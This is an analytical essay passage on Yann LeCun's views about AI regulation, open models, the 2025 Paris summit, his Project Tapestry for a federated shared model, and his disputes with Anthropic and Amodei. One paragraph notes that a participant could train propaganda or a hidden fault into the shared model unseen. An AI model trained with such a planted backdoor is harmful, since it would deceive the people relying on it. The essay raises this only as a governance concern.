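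They wanted the money to come through the European Competitiveness Fund and the next EU research programme. They pointed out that American companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure that year, while the EU had put tens of billions of euros into large AI computing centres. Their other demands included a single set of company rules that firms could use throughout the EU, equal treatment of employee stock options in every country, and more open data. They also wanted pension funds and insurers to invest more savings in growing European companies, and governments to act as "anchor customers", whose early orders give a young company a dependable income.

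Much of this repeats the French AI Commission's 2024 proposals, which included redirecting household savings into innovation, partly by changing the tax treatment of life insurance. Aghion and LeCun put their names to both documents. In 2024 LeCun worked for an American company, and a programme to make France less dependent on American technology had, at best, both benefits and drawbacks for his employer. By 2026 he chaired a French start-up of the kind that would benefit from research grants, easier access to capital and government orders. The letter described by Stanciuc therefore deserves the same caution as LeCun's statements for Meta. His interest in the proposals does not make them wrong, and his support for the earlier report is some evidence that he did not adopt them merely because he had founded a company.

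The move also affects how to interpret his other opinions. His dismissal of large language models went against Meta's interest when he worked there, because the company was spending heavily on them, but it is now part of the case for investing in his own business, AMI Labs. His warnings about regulatory capture fit his new job better, since a young company would find expensive rules harder to bear than Meta did. But a start-up can lobby too, and one that has official recognition and is asking for public money has its own reasons to want a say in policy.

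## What did LeCun say at the Paris summit, and did it go his way?

LeCun seems not to have commented publicly on the Seoul summit of May 2024. At a science forum in Seoul that December, he asked governments not to make laws that would hinder AI development, according to DT Next's *AI revolution yet to come, regulations may hinder innovation* (2024). He made much the same request in Paris two months later.

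National leaders met in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, but LeCun's best-documented remarks come from the days just before. The summit's scientific programme drew more than 3,800 people to a university campus outside the city on 6–7 February. LeCun told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by International Business Times Australia, that governments "must agree not to regulate research and development" or the exchange of scientific information. He said such regulation would be "a disaster" because it would leave AI in the hands of a tiny number of companies. He had held the same position before Bletchley, and again he did not ask governments to leave finished products unregulated.

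LeCun also said at the summit that "governments should support open source AI", according to heise online's *Meta's head of AI*. At a party for the tenth anniversary of Meta's Paris laboratory, he repeated his charge that parts of Silicon Valley suffer from a superiority complex. He said its final stage is to assume that anyone else with a good idea must have cheated. He was probably thinking of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose cheap and powerful model had just startled the American companies.

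At Davos two weeks earlier, LeCun had predicted that open models would become "dominant over proprietary systems", according to Digital Watch's *Debating Technology* (2025). Open models are still four to eight months behind closed ones in capability, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, though the gap had narrowed over two years. Keeping their methods secret therefore gains companies little time. The narrowing doesn't prove that open research is more inventive, since a developer can also catch up by training a model on the output of a better one.

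Like LeCun, most of the scientists who debated the question at the scientific meeting favoured open and transparent AI as a way to avoid a concentration of power, according to Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025). LeCun's own talk was mainly about the limits of current machine learning and the need for systems that can represent the world, reason and plan.

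### A model that many countries train together

LeCun's most original proposal is that data centres in many countries should train one open model together. He began promoting the idea in about 2023 and took it to the UN Security Council before the Paris summit. He explained it most fully in a 2026 speech at UN Open Source Week in New York, which *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes. By then it had become Project Tapestry, which LeCun runs with the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open AI.

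In LeCun's plan, each participant, such as a country, university or company, digitises its own cultural material and trains a copy of the model on it in its own data centre. The participants share the resulting weights with one another, but never the texts or recordings. LeCun calls this a form of federated learning. In the usual version, a coordinator averages everyone's weights into a common model and sends it back to the participants for another round of training. LeCun wants the exchanges to happen as often as possible. Anyone could download the final model and adapt it to a particular language, set of values or line of business.

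He means this to solve the problem he had raised with the US Senate, that people may come to depend on a few companies' AI assistants for everything they read. Every assistant is biased, he says, just as every newspaper is, so people need many to choose from. But most countries cannot afford to build a leading model, and he describes the existing national models as good but not great. He argues that countries could overtake the proprietary systems by pooling their computing power and material, without handing their data to anyone. While he worked at Meta, he tried and failed to interest its leadership in the plan, so it was not simply company policy.

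LeCun has said much less about who would govern the model. He told the UN audience that the project could be "completely self-organised" and that experts could join without anyone's authorisation. Somebody would still have to decide which contributions to accept, how much each should count, and how the common model should be trained to describe a border that two participants dispute. This is harder because the data is private. A participant could train propaganda or a hidden fault into its copy, and the others would receive only a very long list of numbers. Each country could correct some of the common model's faults when adapting it, but only those it had noticed.

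LeCun also left questions about misuse unanswered. In the Davos discussion, the moderator asked him how a model could be both open and safe. He said that Meta's terms forbade dangerous uses, and that the company adjusted its models and had people attack them before release to keep them from producing nonsense or toxic answers. But "there is a limit to how well that works", he said, according to Digital Watch's transcript, and users could still break through. Meta alone controlled its models until it released them. In his speech to the UN, LeCun did not explain who would test a model with dozens of makers, or who could stop its release if the tests went badly.

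### What the summit delivered

LeCun does not seem to have commented publicly on the summit's change of direction, but he probably welcomed it, given what he had said about Bletchley and what he asked for in Paris.

The organisers divided the programme into five streams: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance. Bouverot, who had co-chaired the French AI Commission on which LeCun sat, said before the summit that there was currently no evidence of a risk that AI would escape human control. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* records that the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

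President Macron was more balanced. He told reporters that having no rules would be dangerous but that Europe also ran "the opposite risk" of giving itself too many (Hamill, 2025, *Academics and industry leaders share wishlists for the Paris AI summit*). He announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, much of it private. Ursula von der Leyen promised to cut red tape, and Vance warned that Europe's rules could kill the industry just as it was taking off (Walt, 2025, *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks*).

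Much of this was not quite what LeCun had asked for, since he objected to limits on research and the politicians were mostly complaining about rules for businesses and their products. Soon after the summit, the European Union dropped a proposed directive that would have helped people claim compensation when an AI system harmed them. LeCun says he accepts rules of that kind, which apply to products in use. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, told Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* that she often asks people to name the laws that stand in the way of progress, and that in many areas there are none.

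Open models got more support in Paris than at Bletchley. The final declaration, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) among others, lists "solutions" among its three main principles and says these should focus on open AI models that comply with each country's legal framework. It also makes avoiding market concentration a priority. The summit launched a foundation called Current AI, with an initial €400 million, to pay for public datasets, open-source tools and work on transparency. The French AI Commission had wanted €500 million a year for similar purposes. Computer Weekly lists Google and Salesforce among the foundation's core partners, and several of its interviewees worried that companies would interpret "public interest" to suit themselves. Nobody at the summit committed money to a shared model of the kind LeCun had described.

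The declaration also lacks the promise he wanted most, that governments would leave research and development alone. Fifty-eight states signed it, including China and India, together with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that the British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. It adds that many observers attributed the American refusal to language about diversity and inclusion. Neither reason had much to do with open models. But without the United States' signature, the declaration could do little to influence most of the companies whose power worried LeCun.

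LeCun probably deserves only modest credit for the friendlier mood in Paris. A new American administration opposed regulation, France wanted investment, and DeepSeek had just shown that an outsider could nearly match the leading American models at much lower cost. He had been making the same case since 2023, and governments became more receptive when his argument suited their economic plans.

### What the critics thought was missing

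The International AI Safety Report, which Britain had commissioned from Bengio at Bletchley, came out in full on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the leaders met (UK government, 2025). Nearly 100 experts worked on it. They treated scams, faked images, biased output and unreliability as established harms, and found that no combination of known techniques fully prevents them. They saw growing evidence of further dangers, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but disagreed about how far off these were, according to the law firm Wiggin.

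Bengio presented the report at a university in Paris on 6 February, the day the summit's scientific programme opened. The Sun Malaysia's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* quotes him as saying that proof of additional risks, such as biological attacks or cyberattacks, was "steadily appearing". The leaders' declaration praised Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but it did not take up the report's warnings. An account of the summit published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calls the report "somewhat out of kilter" with a meeting that preferred tools to rules.

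The speakers mostly celebrated AI's benefits, as Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reports. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement from Anthropic. He expected AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2030 at the latest and possibly by 2026 or 2027. He wanted governments to make companies disclose how they carry out their safety plans, and to help measure the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and of AI acting on its own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was harsher when a draft of the declaration leaked, calling its omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.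 The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign.

In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from Bletchley's talk of existential threats but still thought the meeting a missed opportunity for global governance. Their view counts against the idea that the summit had to choose between LeCun and Bengio. A government can doubt that AI will escape human control and still want enforceable rules on the harms that Bengio's experts considered established.

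The critics were right that the summit neglected safety. The governments had commissioned a review of the evidence and received it before the summit, but agreed on almost nothing in response. LeCun could reply that the experts disagreed about the most serious risks, but their disagreement was a reason to discuss the evidence in Paris.

### The accusation against Anthropic

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to carry out a large cyberattack with very little human involvement. US Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun, still at Meta, told him on X that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". He said they were using "dubious studies" to frighten people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence (Fortune, 2025). David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation,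 according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

The attack was an odd basis for this charge. The hackers had used Anthropic's own closed model, so the report embarrassed the company and gave no direct evidence against open models. It is still indirectly relevant to them, because Anthropic could detect the attackers and shut their accounts, which nobody can do to people running a model on their own machines. Evidence of the danger also came from outside Anthropic. The AI Security Institute found that in 2025 models began to complete cyber tasks that usually require ten years of experience, up from only apprentice-level tasks two years earlier.

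LeCun also spoke at the next summit, in India in February 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) records no comment from him on the direction of the summits. Asked whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he said "possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he had thought at a UN conference the year before that human-level AI was possible within five to ten years. In India he also said that running AI models was still too expensive for most of the world, and that whether everyone benefited was a political question, not a technical one.

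### Printing presses and export bans

LeCun returned to the subject of open models in June 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, where he accused Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal. In the recording on Dailymotion, he extends the printing press comparison he had used against the six-month pause. He said printing brought Europe 200 years of religious conflict but also spread literacy, science and democracy. He argued that language models likewise spread knowledge, and that anyone who blocks them out of fear is "a medieval obscurantist".

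The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because two centuries of religious wars are a great harm to accept, even in exchange for the Enlightenment. The comparison also depends on his claim that language models only pass on what people already know. He admitted to the UN that they could invent new things "a little bit" in mathematics and programming, and programming is the skill that matters for cyberattacks. When the interviewer at VivaTech raised that danger, LeCun said he was no security expert but did not think any security expert really believed it. Many of the specialists who worked on Bengio's report took AI-enabled hacking seriously.

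The week before, the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most powerful models on grounds of national security, according to Maddyness. Anthropic had also limited an earlier model that was good at finding software flaws to a select group of companies, a decision LeCun called "nothing more than a form of control". The order strengthened LeCun's argument. Whatever the merits of either decision, a French hospital or an Indian bank that relies on such a model can lose it overnight through no fault of its own, while no government can take back a model that the hospital has already downloaded. That irreversibility also worried the delegates at Bletchley, and a country's view of it will depend on whether it is more afraid of misuse or of being cut off.

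In New York, LeCun called the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons "very widely overstated". He argued that a recipe for a bioweapon is fairly easy to find but the weapon is extremely hard to make, and that software that finds weaknesses can also help defenders. His point about recipes was stronger when AI models could only repeat what was in books. The AI Security Institute reports that models now outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work, which is part of the difficulty his argument relied on, though getting advice is still far from having a finished weapon.

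### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered the general accusation on 27 July 2026, without naming LeCun. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and officials in Washington were considering restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter defending open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign. For LeCun this was a striking change, since in 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft had supported licences for training very large models.

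In Anthropic's (2026) statement, Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that banning American firms from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but said it would not stop criminals. He asked instead for tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, action against companies that copy American models on an industrial scale by training on their output, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the claim in the companies' letter that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology an attacker might work quickly while a defence took years.

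This refutes LeCun's literal charge that Anthropic wanted to outlaw open source. He offered no evidence for it at VivaTech, and Anthropic's published position is different. But his suspicion had some basis. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece hostile to the company, quotes Amodei as once telling the Senate that open-source models were "going down a very dangerous path". A test with the same rules for everyone could also favor closed models in practice. Amodei wrote that open models are harder to guard and impossible to recall, so an open model could fail a test that an equally capable closed one passed. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* considers the position defensible in principle but notes that a rich laboratory can bear the cost more easily than a small open-source team.

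Amodei replies that less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. That would spare most small teams, since few can afford to train anything near the frontier. It would not help Project Tapestry, which aims to match the best proprietary models and has no single company to arrange the tests, pay for them or take responsibility for the results. LeCun would have to settle who governs the shared model before the project could comply with such a rule.

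In August, after the reply, Sacks again called Amodei's strategy regulatory capture, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).
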